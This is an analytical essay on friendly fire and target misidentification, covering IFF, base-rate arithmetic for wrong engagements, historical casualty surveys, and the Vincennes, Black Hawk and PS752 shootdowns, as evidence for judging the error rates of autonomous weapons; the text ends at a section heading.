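# Friendly fire, mistaken targets and face-recognition errors as evidence about autonomous weapons

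## How targets are identified and how mistakes are counted

Friendly fire, which military writers often call fratricide, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, begins its history of the problem on a foggy evening in Pennsylvania in November 1758. Two detachments of the British Army, one of them under George Washington, mistook each other for the French and opened fire, and between 13 and 40 men died. Many such cases result from misidentification, which means mistaking a friend, a civilian or a harmless object for an enemy target, and the same error also kills civilians in war.

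Armed forces now have weapons that can attack the wrong target on their own. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. People disagree about whether such weapons would make more or fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Two kinds of evidence are relevant: the record of people and partly automated systems shooting at the wrong thing, and the measured error rates of software that recognises vehicles, ships or faces outside the laboratory. Comparing them requires knowing at which stage of an attack the mistakes happen and what total each percentage is calculated from.

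### The steps of an attack

An attack starts with detecting a possible target, through signs such as movement among the trees, a blip on a radar screen or incoming fire. The next step is classification, which determines whether a blob in a thermal sight is a warm rock or a vehicle, then whether the vehicle has wheels or tracks, and then, if it has tracks, whether it is a tank or a personnel carrier. Identification determines whose tank it is. This can be the hardest part, because friends and enemies sometimes drive the same tank. In the 1991 Gulf War, Syrian units on the American side had the same Soviet models as the Iraqis. Someone then decides whether to fire. An infantryman who knows that a tank is hostile may still hold fire if his rocket cannot damage it. The last step is firing. Each decision to fire at one target counts as one engagement, whether or not the shot hits.

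Machines first took over the two ends of this sequence, with radar detecting targets and guidance systems steering missiles. They have taken over the steps in between more slowly, and people have kept the decision to fire longest. In the late 1950s the United States began to run its air defence through a computer system called SAGE. According to the think tank CNAS (2021), SAGE turned reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range. The operators then ordered the engagement. Automatic target recognition software now does part of the classifying, using sensor images to recognise objects such as vehicles or ships, and radio systems do part of the identifying.

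According to the Office of Technology Assessment, very few friendly-fire incidents come purely from mechanical malfunction. Modern weapons nearly always hit what the shooter aims at, but the shooter has aimed at the wrong thing. Earlier failures usually lead to that error. In US Army figures on 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, poor coordination accounted for 45% and misidentification of the target for 26%. For example, a unit gets lost, its radio message does not arrive, and a gunner who expects nobody friendly in that direction mistakes its tank for an enemy tank.

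Correct information at any one step can break such a chain. In one computer simulation of land combat, friendly fire disappeared entirely when the modelled forces had perfect knowledge of where everyone was, and also when they had perfect means of identification instead. The maker of a better sensor and the maker of a better radio can therefore each truthfully promise to prevent 75% of incidents, because either product could prevent the same incident. It also follows that when a weapon runs the whole sequence alone, on its own sensor, there are fewer steps at which outside information could break the chain.

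### IFF and the unknown object

Identification friend or foe, or IFF, is a radio question-and-answer system. It was developed during the Second World War, when radar operators could detect aircraft at night and through cloud but couldn't tell whose they were. In the Mark XII system, long the American standard, a radar detects an aircraft, and an interrogator whose antenna points the same way as the radar's sends a query at 1.03 gigahertz. A transponder (a receiver that transmits an automatic reply) aboard the aircraft answers in all directions at 1.09 gigahertz. The interrogator's equipment matches the answer to the direction of the radar beam and labels the blip on the screen as friendly.

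Without encryption, an enemy could send queries to make aircraft reveal themselves, or imitate the reply to pass as a friend. The secure military query therefore carries up to 32 pulses of encrypted information, and the transponder ignores any query that lacks a valid code. Forces have to change the encryption keys often, since an enemy could otherwise record a genuine query and play it back. Since about 2016, NATO members have been moving to a newer encrypted mode, Mode 5, which works on the same principle.

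All this makes a reply strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. IFF therefore sorts aircraft into friends and unknowns, with enemies among the unknowns. A friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or switched off. If its key is out of date, the transponder will reject a genuine friendly query as counterfeit and not reply, as designed. An ally may have incompatible equipment, and a light civilian aircraft may carry no transponder.

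To identify targets that do not identify themselves, a shooter needs what engineers call noncooperative identification, which relies on features the target reveals unintentionally, such as its radar echo, engines or radio frequencies. A radar fine enough to tell aircraft apart by their echoes needs a library of echoes for every type, from every angle and with every load of weapons. Even then, some aircraft are hard to distinguish. The Soviet Su-27 fighter, for example, looks much like the American F-14 from head-on. An enemy who learns which features the software relies on will also try to change them.

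Some aircraft and vehicles will therefore remain unidentified, and forces need a rule for them. The rules of engagement (standing orders on when to fire) depend on whether shooting a friend or sparing an enemy would do more harm. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the US Navy treats an aircraft approaching a carrier in wartime as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least no threat, because one attacker getting through could cripple the ship. Fighters defending a wide area do the reverse, because an intruder they let pass will meet another layer of defence further on. Tank crews tend towards the Navy's rule, because they are protecting themselves and whoever shoots first has a large advantage.

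Fear moves people along this scale even when their orders stay the same. In exercises at the US Army's National Training Center, friendly fire became rarer as the range got shorter, as expected, since close things are easier to recognise, but it rose sharply at very short range, in the chaos of close combat. Air-defence crews who had just come under simulated attack were much more likely to call the next aircraft hostile, whatever it was. So a soldier has no single error rate. One of the better arguments for software is that it does not get frightened, though its error rate also changes with the conditions.

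### Three kinds of system

Much of the argument over autonomous weapons mixes together three things that carry out different steps of the attack.

An automated defence system, such as the Patriot air-defence missile, protects a base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Operators supervise it and can intervene if they have time. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide. It does not fire weapons itself. SAGE was an early system of a similar kind. An autonomous weapon goes out and chooses its own target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. A recent example is the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in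 February 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it operates autonomously, and it can reportedly pick targets with AI after losing all radio contact.

The lines between the three are less clear than that. No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). The most cited definition, from the US Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon can search for, track, identify and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact, and still count as "semi-autonomous" if an operator chose the target. An automated defence system that selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches counts as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon.

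Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole model of tank. Just Security describes a case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say that a person selected those tanks.

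The same hardware can also count as autonomous or not, depending on how it is used. The Altius drone, from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, yet in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. Removing that requirement would make the drone an autonomous weapon without any change to the machine. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues for treating the targeting software itself as a weapon system, since the software selects the targets. That seems right at least as a guide to the evidence, because when an operator approves whatever the software proposes, the software's error rate is the one that matters, however the weapon is officially classified.

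### Error rates

When a person or a machine classifies objects as targets or non-targets, four quantities describe the results.

- The detection rate, *h*, is the share of real targets that it correctly recognises as targets.
- The false-positive rate, *F*, is the share of non-targets that it wrongly calls targets.
- The base rate, *b*, is the share of real targets among everything it looks at.
- The wrong-engagement share is the share of all engagements aimed at something that was not a lawful enemy target.

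The first two describe the observer (under given conditions), and the base rate describes the surroundings. The wrong-engagement share depends on all three. Out of *N* objects, *bN* are real targets, and the observer flags *hbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* objects are friends, civilians, trucks and rocks, and the observer flags *F*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. If it fires at everything it flags and at nothing else, *N* cancels out and

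wrong share = *F*(1 − *b*) / (*F*(1 − *b*) + *hb*)

In a hypothetical case, 10 of 1,000 objects are enemies. The system finds 90% of the enemies, which is 9, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 objects, which is 49.5 on average. If it engages every object it flags, it makes 58.5 engagements on average, and about 85% of them are wrong.

This system classifies about 950 of the 1,000 objects correctly (it flags 9 enemies and leaves 940.5 other objects alone), so its maker can call it 95% accurate. But most of the objects it fires at are not enemies. The accuracy figure is high mainly because it includes the roughly 940 easy cases in which the system correctly did nothing.

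Accuracy in the first sense is close to useless here. A system that never flagged anything would score 99%.

A better detection rate barely helps. If the system found all 10 enemies, the share of its engagements that were wrong would fall only from 85% to 83%. The base rate matters much more. If 500 out of 1,000 objects were enemies, the same system would flag 450 of them and 25 of the other objects, so about 5% of its engagements would be wrong. The share of wrong engagements measured on a test range with plenty of enemy tanks can therefore mean very little on a road full of civilian traffic.

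The false-positive rate is the quantity that a designer can change. Recognition software typically gives each object a score and declares it a target when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold spares more friends and civilians but also lets more enemies through. The Navy and the area defenders face the same choice and make it in opposite directions.

The same arithmetic applies to IFF. If 2 of 100 aircraft are hostile and 5% of the other 98 have no working transponder, a gunner who fired at every aircraft that did not answer would hit both enemies and about 5 others. Roughly 70% of the engagements would be wrong, even though 95% of the harmless aircraft had answered correctly. The Office of Technology Assessment says an identification device with 90% reliability is good enough as a last check, because human eyes and common sense already prevent most potential friendly fire,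 but would be disastrous as a replacement for them.

Friendly-fire deaths can also be divided by different totals. In the 1991 Gulf War, American fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24%. Dividing the same 35 deaths by the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed gives a rate well under 1%. The first figure gives some indication of where the danger to American soldiers came from, and the second of how American firepower was distributed. Neither is a wrong-engagement share, because both count deaths rather than decisions to fire, and both leave out civilians. A false-positive rate is even harder to get from casualty records, because it requires a count of all the friends and civilians whom soldiers saw, considered and left alone, and a gunner who holds fire on a friendly truck has no engagement to report.

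## The 1991 Gulf War and the rate of friendly fire across wars

The 24% figure from the 1991 Gulf War came as a shock because military writers had long put friendly fire at about 2% of casualties. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed older medical evidence and concluded that the 2% figure had always been wrong and that 1991 was perhaps not so unusual.

### The old figure and the casualty surveys

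The most cited source for the 2% was a 1982 study by Charles Shrader, an Army officer who had collected reports of friendly-fire incidents from the First World War to Vietnam. This method is likely to understate the rate, because it counts only the incidents that somebody recognised and wrote down but divides them by the total for all casualties.

In *Friendly Fire*, Sa'adah (1992), an Army doctor, instead used casualty surveys, which are attempts to establish who fired on each casualty in one defined fight. He found five such surveys from before 1991. Some had been in the open literature for 30 years, but he knew of no earlier paper on friendly fire that mentioned them. The Office of Technology Assessment took its main table from him.

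James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon, carried out the earliest of these studies on the Pacific island of New Georgia and in Burma in 1943 and 1944. He kept a diary of the casualties who reached his aid station and interviewed the survivors in rest camps. He was mainly interested in body armour. Among his 370 casualties, American weapons caused 16% of the deaths and 19% of the wounds. Hopkins wrote that higher command was probably unaware of this, and half a century later he could not recall anyone asking him about it.

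On Bougainville, another Pacific island, a team of surgeons and technicians studied two divisions for 66 days in 1944, using X-rays and recovered bullets as well as interviews, and performing autopsies on about a quarter of the dead. In Vietnam, Army teams collected data on almost 6,000 casualties between 1967 and 1969 but had not planned to study friendly fire. Sa'adah had to infer it from the wounds, so he counted casualties from four weapons that almost certainly only Americans and their allies had: the M16 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, artillery and the Claymore mine. The result is a minimum because it leaves out everything else Americans fired or dropped.

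The older surveys had counted some accidents as friendly fire, such as a soldier shooting himself while cleaning his rifle. Sa'adah recalculated their figures using the Army's stricter 1992 definition, under which the shooter must have meant to hit the enemy.

| Survey | Casualties examined | Friendly fire, as first reported | Friendly fire, 1992 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 370 | 18% | 14% |
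| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,788 | 12% | 12% |
| Bougainville autopsies, 1944 | 99 deaths | 30% | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | not calculated | at least 11% |
| Vietnam autopsies, 1967–68 | 500 deaths | not calculated | at least 10% |

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded from this that 15 to 20% may be normal, which goes somewhat beyond the data. Under the stricter definition, most of the figures are between 10 and 14%, and the one much higher figure comes from a small group of bodies that the doctors chose based on their own workload and the bodies' condition. The surveys from the Second World War all cover infantry on Pacific islands or in Burma, and none covers the tank battles and bombing in Europe. The office's summary also mentions Korea, but its table has no Korean survey. Still, wherever someone examined the casualties one by one, friendly fire accounted for at least 10%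 of them, so the 2% figure was much too low.

### Why the 1991 share was so high

The Office of Technology Assessment listed four explanations for the 24%: American losses were very low, the war was too short for troops to learn from experience, nearly all the shells in the air were American, and American ammunition left traces that made friendly fire undeniable.

Low losses to the enemy did raise friendly fire's share of American deaths. American fire killed 35 Americans, and another 113 died in combat. If the enemy had killed 1,000, the same 35 deaths would have made up about 3% of the total. The point about American shells is much the same, because an enemy who rarely shoots kills few people. But neither point justifies the 2% figure, because the surveys found rates of 10% or more in fights where the enemy was shooting back hard.

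Inexperience is a weaker explanation. The Pentagon told Congress that such incidents should decrease markedly as troops gained experience, but the ground war lasted only four days, too short to test this. The Vietnam survey covers two years in the middle of a long war, and the share there was still at least 11%. The Pentagon's list of incidents suggests that pace and darkness mattered more. Of the 16 ground-to-ground incidents listed, 13 happened on 26 and 27 February, when armoured units were advancing fast, often at night and sometimes in rain or smoke.

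The traces came from depleted uranium shells, which only American tanks fired, and a quick test after the war could show whether one had hit a vehicle. When the Pentagon published its findings in August 1991, the *Washington Post* reported, in a headline cited by Sa'adah, that the friendly-fire tally had tripled. Similarly, in the Second World War, American warships used coloured dye in their shells so that each could identify its own splashes. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 hits stained green, the dye colour used by another American cruiser.

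This last explanation seems to account for much of the apparent jump between earlier wars and 1991, since it implies that people missed friendly fire in the earlier wars. The 1991 count may still be too low, because uranium identifies hits by tank shells but not by bullets or bombs. The Pentagon never said it had traced every casualty to a weapon, so Sa'adah treats its figures as minimums.

A stricter definition of friendly fire would lower the rate. Eight of the 35 deaths came from a missile that malfunctioned in flight and an artillery shell that burst early. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that such cases would count as accidents under the strictest definition. Without them, friendly fire accounts for 27 of 140 deaths, or 19%.

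### Deaths and decisions to fire

None of these percentages is a wrong-engagement share. In exercises at the National Training Center, where lasers simulate gunfire and detectors record the hits, friendly fire accounted for only about 1% of all the vehicles that visiting units lost. The lasers don't penetrate dust, which probably hides some friendly fire. But the figure is also low partly because the resident "enemy" force, which trains there all year, is extremely good and destroys a great many vehicles. The Iraqi army destroyed few American vehicles. Friendly fire's share of losses can therefore differ widely just because one enemy is better than another.

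Suppose an army makes 10,000 engagements and aims 30 of them at its own side, killing one soldier each time. Its error rate is 0.3%. Friendly fire causes 1% of the army's deaths if the enemy kills 3,000 of its soldiers, 23% if the enemy kills 100, and 100% if the enemy kills none.

The number of deaths per mistake varies too. Nobody died in 13 of the 28 incidents on the Pentagon's list for 1991. In one of the others, on 27 February, American tanks fired on a group of five tanks and five Bradley armoured vehicles, killing six soldiers. Near Saint-Lô in July 1944, American bombers killed 111 of their own troops in a day, partly because later waves aimed at a dust cloud that the wind was blowing towards American lines.

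Comparing soldiers with an autonomous weapon requires the share of attacks aimed at the wrong target. Nobody counted all attacks in 1991, but the Office of Technology Assessment mentions dozens of mistaken ones against tens of thousands of proper ones. Taking 28 mistaken attacks and 20,000 proper ones gives a rate of about 0.14%. This is very rough, because one listed incident can cover many shots and the list leaves out civilians, but it shows how misleading the 24% figure could be as a benchmark. A weapon that aimed 10% of its attacks at its own side would seem much better than the soldiers of 1991 if that 10% were compared with the 24%, but its error rate would be about 70 times theirs.

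Exercises give a better count of friendly fire by artillery. At the training centre, 3.6% of artillery missions hit friendly troops. Only about a third of the missions hit anything, so about a tenth of the missions that hit something hit friendly troops.

### What goes wrong

Of 58 earlier direct-fire incidents, the Army attributed 45% to poor coordination, 26% to misidentification and 19% to inexperience. The causes of the remaining 10% are unknown. The categories overlap, because a gunner who has lost his bearings must also fail to recognise a friendly tank before he shoots at it.

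It may be more useful to ask what information would have stopped the shot, as a RAND study of simulated battles at the training centre did. In half the cases, the shooter needed only to know where a neighbouring unit was. In another third, he needed the position of a single stray vehicle. In the remaining sixth, the friendly vehicle was so close to the enemy that only an identification device would have been certain to help. Better recognition of what is in the gunsight, by a person or a computer, therefore addresses only part of the problem.

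But a gunsight sometimes prevents friendly fire. In 1991 an American tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more vehicles appeared, moving the same way. The unit had received radio confirmation that all friendly forces were behind it. One gunner noticed in his thermal sight that the vehicles had hot wheels, as American infantry vehicles do, and called out to hold fire. They were American scouts who had got ahead of their unit.

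### The engineers at Umm Hajul

On the night of 26 February 1991, five engineers of the 1st Armored Division were waiting beside a broken-down ammunition carrier near Umm Hajul in Iraq. *Operation Desert Storm* (1995), an inquiry by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes in detail what happened to them.

A neighbouring unit, the 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment, had orders to take an airfield just north of the line between its area and the division's. It twice asked for a 5-kilometre buffer zone south of the line. The division refused both times, saying that it had supply vehicles there and that no enemy was present. The regiment then told its troops not to fire across the line, and to fire only if fired upon. But it had also given them several different map positions for the airfield, one of them south of the line, and warned them that enemy resistance was stiffening.

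At about 2:30 in the morning, some of its vehicles crossed the line without realising it. A captain saw two warm figures in his thermal sight, moving around what he took for buildings. The engineers recognised American tanks through night-vision goggles, assumed help had come, and flashed an infrared light. The captain got permission to fire warning shots. He said his gunner aimed them high and to the left, while the engineers said the first shots came straight at them. His crew then reported return fire, although the engineers said they never fired. GAO thinks the crew may have seen sparks from their own bullets hitting the vehicles. The captain's tank and two Bradleys opened fire and wounded a sergeant.

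After about 30 seconds the shooting stopped, so there was time to correct the mistake. The regimental commander's gunner, about 2 kilometres away, recognised an ammunition carrier and a Humvee and told his commander. An artillery officer thought the burning vehicle looked American and radioed to ask whether his regiment had lost one. Meanwhile the commander of the squadron involved, which was part of the regiment, drove up to within 200 metres. His gunner saw men running, one with something on his back that looked like a grenade launcher. The gunner may have seen the wounded sergeant being carried towards cover by another engineer. The squadron commander refused permission to fire, then gave it. Seconds before the burst, the engineers' lieutenant had sent up a green flare, not knowing that green was the daytime signal and white the night one. The burst killed Corporal Douglas Lance Fielder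 a little over seven minutes after the first shots.

This would probably count as poor coordination in the Army's categories, since nobody would have fired on the engineers if the squadron had stayed on its side of the line. But the thermal sights worked, and several people had identified the vehicles correctly before Fielder died. According to GAO, these people included members of the squadron commander's crew.

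An attack ten days earlier is even more relevant to weapons that depend on computers. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) describes how an Apache helicopter commander saw two vehicles at night and meant to read their position from his screen to a ground commander, but read the wrong line. That line held the search position that ground troops had given him and he had typed in, and the screen showed typed-in and measured positions in the same way. The ground commander, not realizing that the position had come from his own troops, replied that this was exactly where his men had just shot at an enemy vehicle, and told him to fire. A second helicopter's crew had the right position but blamed their navigation system for the difference. "I hope they're not friendlies," the Apache commander said as he fired. His missiles killed two American soldiers and wounded six.

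GAO found no equipment failure that caused the attack. The approval procedure also worked, in that the Apache commander asked and got an answer, but it didn't prevent the mistake because he and the man who answered were relying on the same wrong number.

### Counts from Iraq and Afghanistan

According to Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), two British defence analysts, friendly fire caused 6 of 33 British deaths (18%) and 19 of 139 American deaths (14%) during the invasion of Iraq between 21 March and 30 April 2003. Those totals include deaths from accidents and illness. Among combat deaths alone, friendly fire caused 43% of British deaths and 17% of American deaths.

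The British figure comes from very few events. Two of the six were airmen killed when an American Patriot missile shot down their jet, and another was a marine in a landing craft. Two more died near Basra when a British tank crew mistook other British tanks for the enemy. A board of inquiry found that the crew's map orientation, gun position indicator and laser range finder were all inaccurate. The target would have appeared on the friendly side of a canal if it had been plotted correctly.

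The share of deaths from friendly fire looks far smaller over a longer period. StrategyPage (2010), a military news site, counts 55 US Army incidents with 30 deaths since September 2001, about 1% of combat deaths. The numbers seem to come from a study of the period up to March 2008 by Catherine Webb and Kate Hewett of an Army research laboratory. According to the summary in *From Secrecy News* (2010), Webb and Hewett saw human error as a primary cause of many incidents and thought better supervision and leadership might do the most to prevent them.

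After April 2003, the war changed from armoured columns racing north to patrols against insurgents, which affected both the opportunities for friendly fire and the number of deaths from other causes. This is a more likely explanation for the lower rate of friendly fire than soldiers becoming more than ten times better at recognising each other. Fast movement mattered in the Second World War too, when German and Allied systems for identifying troops from the air worked while the front stood still but broke down once it moved. On one day in August 1944, a British division reported 40 attacks by friendly aircraft. An average over a whole war can hide days like that, and an autonomous weapon could similarly look safe if it were tested only in quiet conditions.

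StrategyPage argues that it has become very difficult for friendly fire to go unrecorded, which is plausible for deaths, but the records can still be badly wrong about what happened. Two Army investigations of the shooting at Umm Hajul concluded that everyone had acted responsibly, but they missed an audio tape of the incident that GAO later found. Several of the men involved received awards for heroism, with citations that mentioned enemy fire and placed the event at an airfield 28 kilometres away. According to GAO, the Army eventually revoked the squadron commander's Bronze Star.

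Even records kept honestly have gaps. American casualty forms had no entry for friendly fire, so in Vietnam clerks filed such cases under "misadventure" or "accidental self-destruction". In Britain, each board of inquiry chooses its own way of sorting causes, and Gadsden and Outteridge point out that this makes it hard to tell whether new equipment or training helps. The people shooting may also not know that they fired on their own side. On Guam in 1944, two American battalions fought each other until each asked the same artillery unit to shell the other.

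Most of these gaps lower the count. An autonomous weapon that logged every attack could therefore look worse than soldiers partly because its record was more complete. Soldiers also have reasons not to report friendly fire. George Washington's report the day after the 1758 shooting in Pennsylvania left out the circumstances. He first wrote about them almost 30 years later, and in his account the other officer fired first.

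## Aircraft shot down by trained crews in 1988, 1994 and 2020

When the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computers were recording on magnetic tape what its radar and IFF equipment picked up. Investigators could compare that record with what the crew remembered. In most friendly-fire cases, they have little except the memories of the people involved. The records were less complete for the two American helicopters shot down over Iraq in 1994 and the Ukrainian airliner shot down over Tehran in 2020. In all three cases, trained people misidentified the aircraft, and someone nearby had the information that would have corrected the mistake.

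### Iran Air 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that can track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. On the morning of 3 July 1988 the ship was near the Strait of Hormuz, fighting Iranian gunboats that had fired on its helicopter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that one gun had jammed, the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, and books were falling off the desks in the control room. Commanders had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used.

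Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, with 290 people on board. Its transponder replied with code 6760 in Mode III, the IFF mode that civil aircraft use and military aircraft can use too. About three minutes later, the Vincennes's identification supervisor reported a different reply, code 1100 in Mode II, which the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the zone from which his set accepted IFF replies stayed over Bandar Abbas. The inquiry concluded that he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

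Another crew member then labelled the aircraft an F-14 on the ship's large display. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the F-14 label stayed on the display.

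Rogers had said he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he held off then because nobody had detected the radar signals a fighter might give off. In the last minute, the man responsible for relaying information about aircraft began calling out that this one was losing height, although his own console showed it climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser had the same figures in front of him but passed on the report without looking at them. Rogers fired two missiles when the aircraft was about 10 miles away, killing everyone on board.

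| | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode II, code 1100 | Mode III, code 6760 only |
| Height at launch | About 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed at launch | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Flight path | Moving into an attack position | Inside its airway, about 3 miles from the centre line |

The investigators asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the gap. Their explanation was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the man calling out the height was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, he may have unconsciously distorted the information to fit. Fatigue and the stress of combat would have made this more likely. The inquiry also offered a simpler possibility, that he had confused the height with the range, which really was falling. One supervisor's memory was also unreliable. He recalled a height of 7,800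 feet, which was the airliner's height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

The crew had some reason to expect a military aircraft. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. Of the ten airliners due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, only flight 655 was going abroad. It is reasonable to start with a strong expectation, but it becomes dangerous when it changes how people read the figures that could prove it wrong.

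The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Some of its crew concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, and its captain judged it to be no threat. Within about a minute of the launch, the Sides broadcast a warning that correctly gave the aircraft's civilian code. But the crew of the Sides were not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying towards them, which may explain their success as much as better judgment does.

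Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, put the real decision time at less than a minute, because the captain was mostly occupied with the gunboats. Checking the altitude on the adviser's console would have taken a second or two. The large display in front of Rogers could not show altitude as it changed, and the inquiry recommended adding that feature.

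The first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour, and outside its normal corridor. All of this was wrong, which would have been much harder to show without the tapes.

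### The Black Hawks

Combat stress explains much less about the shootdown over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. An American-led coalition was keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the area to protect the Kurds. Two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives when two US Air Force F-15 fighters mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-made helicopters, and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's inquiry, reports that officials saw no need for haste. The helicopters were slow and threatened nobody. According to the officer directing the day's flights, the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the no-fly zone.

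The F-15s were there to check that the area was clear before other aircraft entered, so their pilots did not expect to find friendly aircraft already inside. The daily flight schedule listed the Black Hawks but gave only "as required" in place of their flight times. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency, so they could not hear the fighters.

The pilots tried IFF first. The coalition used one Mode I code inside the zone and another outside it, and the Black Hawks were sending the outside code. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely did this and nobody had told them it was wrong. The president of the Air Force inquiry blamed the mismatch for the lack of a Mode I reply, but GAO disagreed. A later Air Force analysis had found that, with the settings the lead pilot described for some of his attempts, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever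 the code. The helicopters were also sending the correct Mode II code. The analysis could not explain why the fighters received nothing.

The lead pilot's first attempt in Mode IV, the encrypted mode, got a friendly reply that lasted only about a second. His next two attempts got no reply, and he later attributed the first one to an equipment anomaly. He weighed the evidence poorly, since even a brief encrypted reply counts for more than silence. The inquiry president's opinion, which GAO printed as an appendix, lists several possible reasons for the silence, including wrong settings, mountains blocking the signal and two helicopters replying at once.

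Meanwhile an AWACS, a radar aircraft that controls other aircraft, was flying over Turkey, and its crew knew the Black Hawks had entered the area. About seven minutes before the shootdown, its equipment began to pick up their IFF signals, and it received them continuously for two minutes. The fighter pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but nobody on the AWACS told them about the helicopters. According to the inquiry's president, the controllers didn't see helicopter flights as an integral part of the operation and didn't routinely monitor them.

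Each fighter pilot then made a single pass to look at the helicopters. The lead pilot told GAO that he looked for three or four seconds, and his wingman (the pilot of the second fighter) for two or three. Both were probably too high, too fast and too far away to see the markings. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on small wings, like the wings on which a Hind carries weapons. When the lead pilot asked for confirmation, the wingman answered "Tally two". The lead pilot took this to mean two Hinds, but the wingman later said he had only meant that he saw two helicopters.

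The rules also required the pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to a commander aboard the AWACS, who could call it off. They did not report this one, and although he overheard their radio calls, he did not expect them to fire so soon. A week earlier, another officer in that role had called F-15s off an Iraqi aircraft, which angered their pilots. The task force's commander also suspected that rivalry played a part, since two F-16 fighters were due in the area 10 to 15 minutes later. GAO faulted the inquiry's report for omitting the duty to contact the AWACS commander and said the report could also have covered the pilots' discipline, but GAO agreed that a chain of errors had led to the misidentification.

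One sentence over the radio from the AWACS would probably have saved the helicopters. Afterwards, the coalition added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. Only the stripes made the helicopters easier to recognise by sight. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident before the shootdown, so there was little warning of these weaknesses in its safety record.

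### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 soon after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports Iran's explanation that the unit had recently moved and nobody had allowed for this, so its radar showed directions that were off by 107 degrees (Iran later said 105). On this account, an airliner leaving Tehran looked to the operator like a hostile aircraft or missile approaching the city.

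The military coordination centre had cleared the flight to depart, so a message could have given the operator the information he needed. In the Iranian account described in WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020), he reported a threat, heard nothing back from his commanders and fired, although the rules required him to wait for an order. The airliner was shot down within about five minutes of take-off, so he had less time than that to detect it, report it and wait for an answer.

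The flight could have been saved if the radar had been properly aligned, if the commanders had answered, or if the missile crew had followed the rule not to fire without an answer.

There are doubts about this account. The unit moved at 04:54, and FlightGlobal notes that four flights left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39. If the radar was on, these aircraft would also have appeared in the wrong place, and someone should have noticed. Iran says the unit was on standby until 06:07, five minutes before flight 752 departed, but a forensic team working for the Canadian government called this claim unsubstantiated in *Command and Control Failures*. The team also argues in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that such a large error should have been obvious to the unit's commanders. Most information about what the operator saw and heard comes from Iran, which had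 reasons to blame one man, so this case is weaker evidence than the other two.

### Whether a machine would have fired

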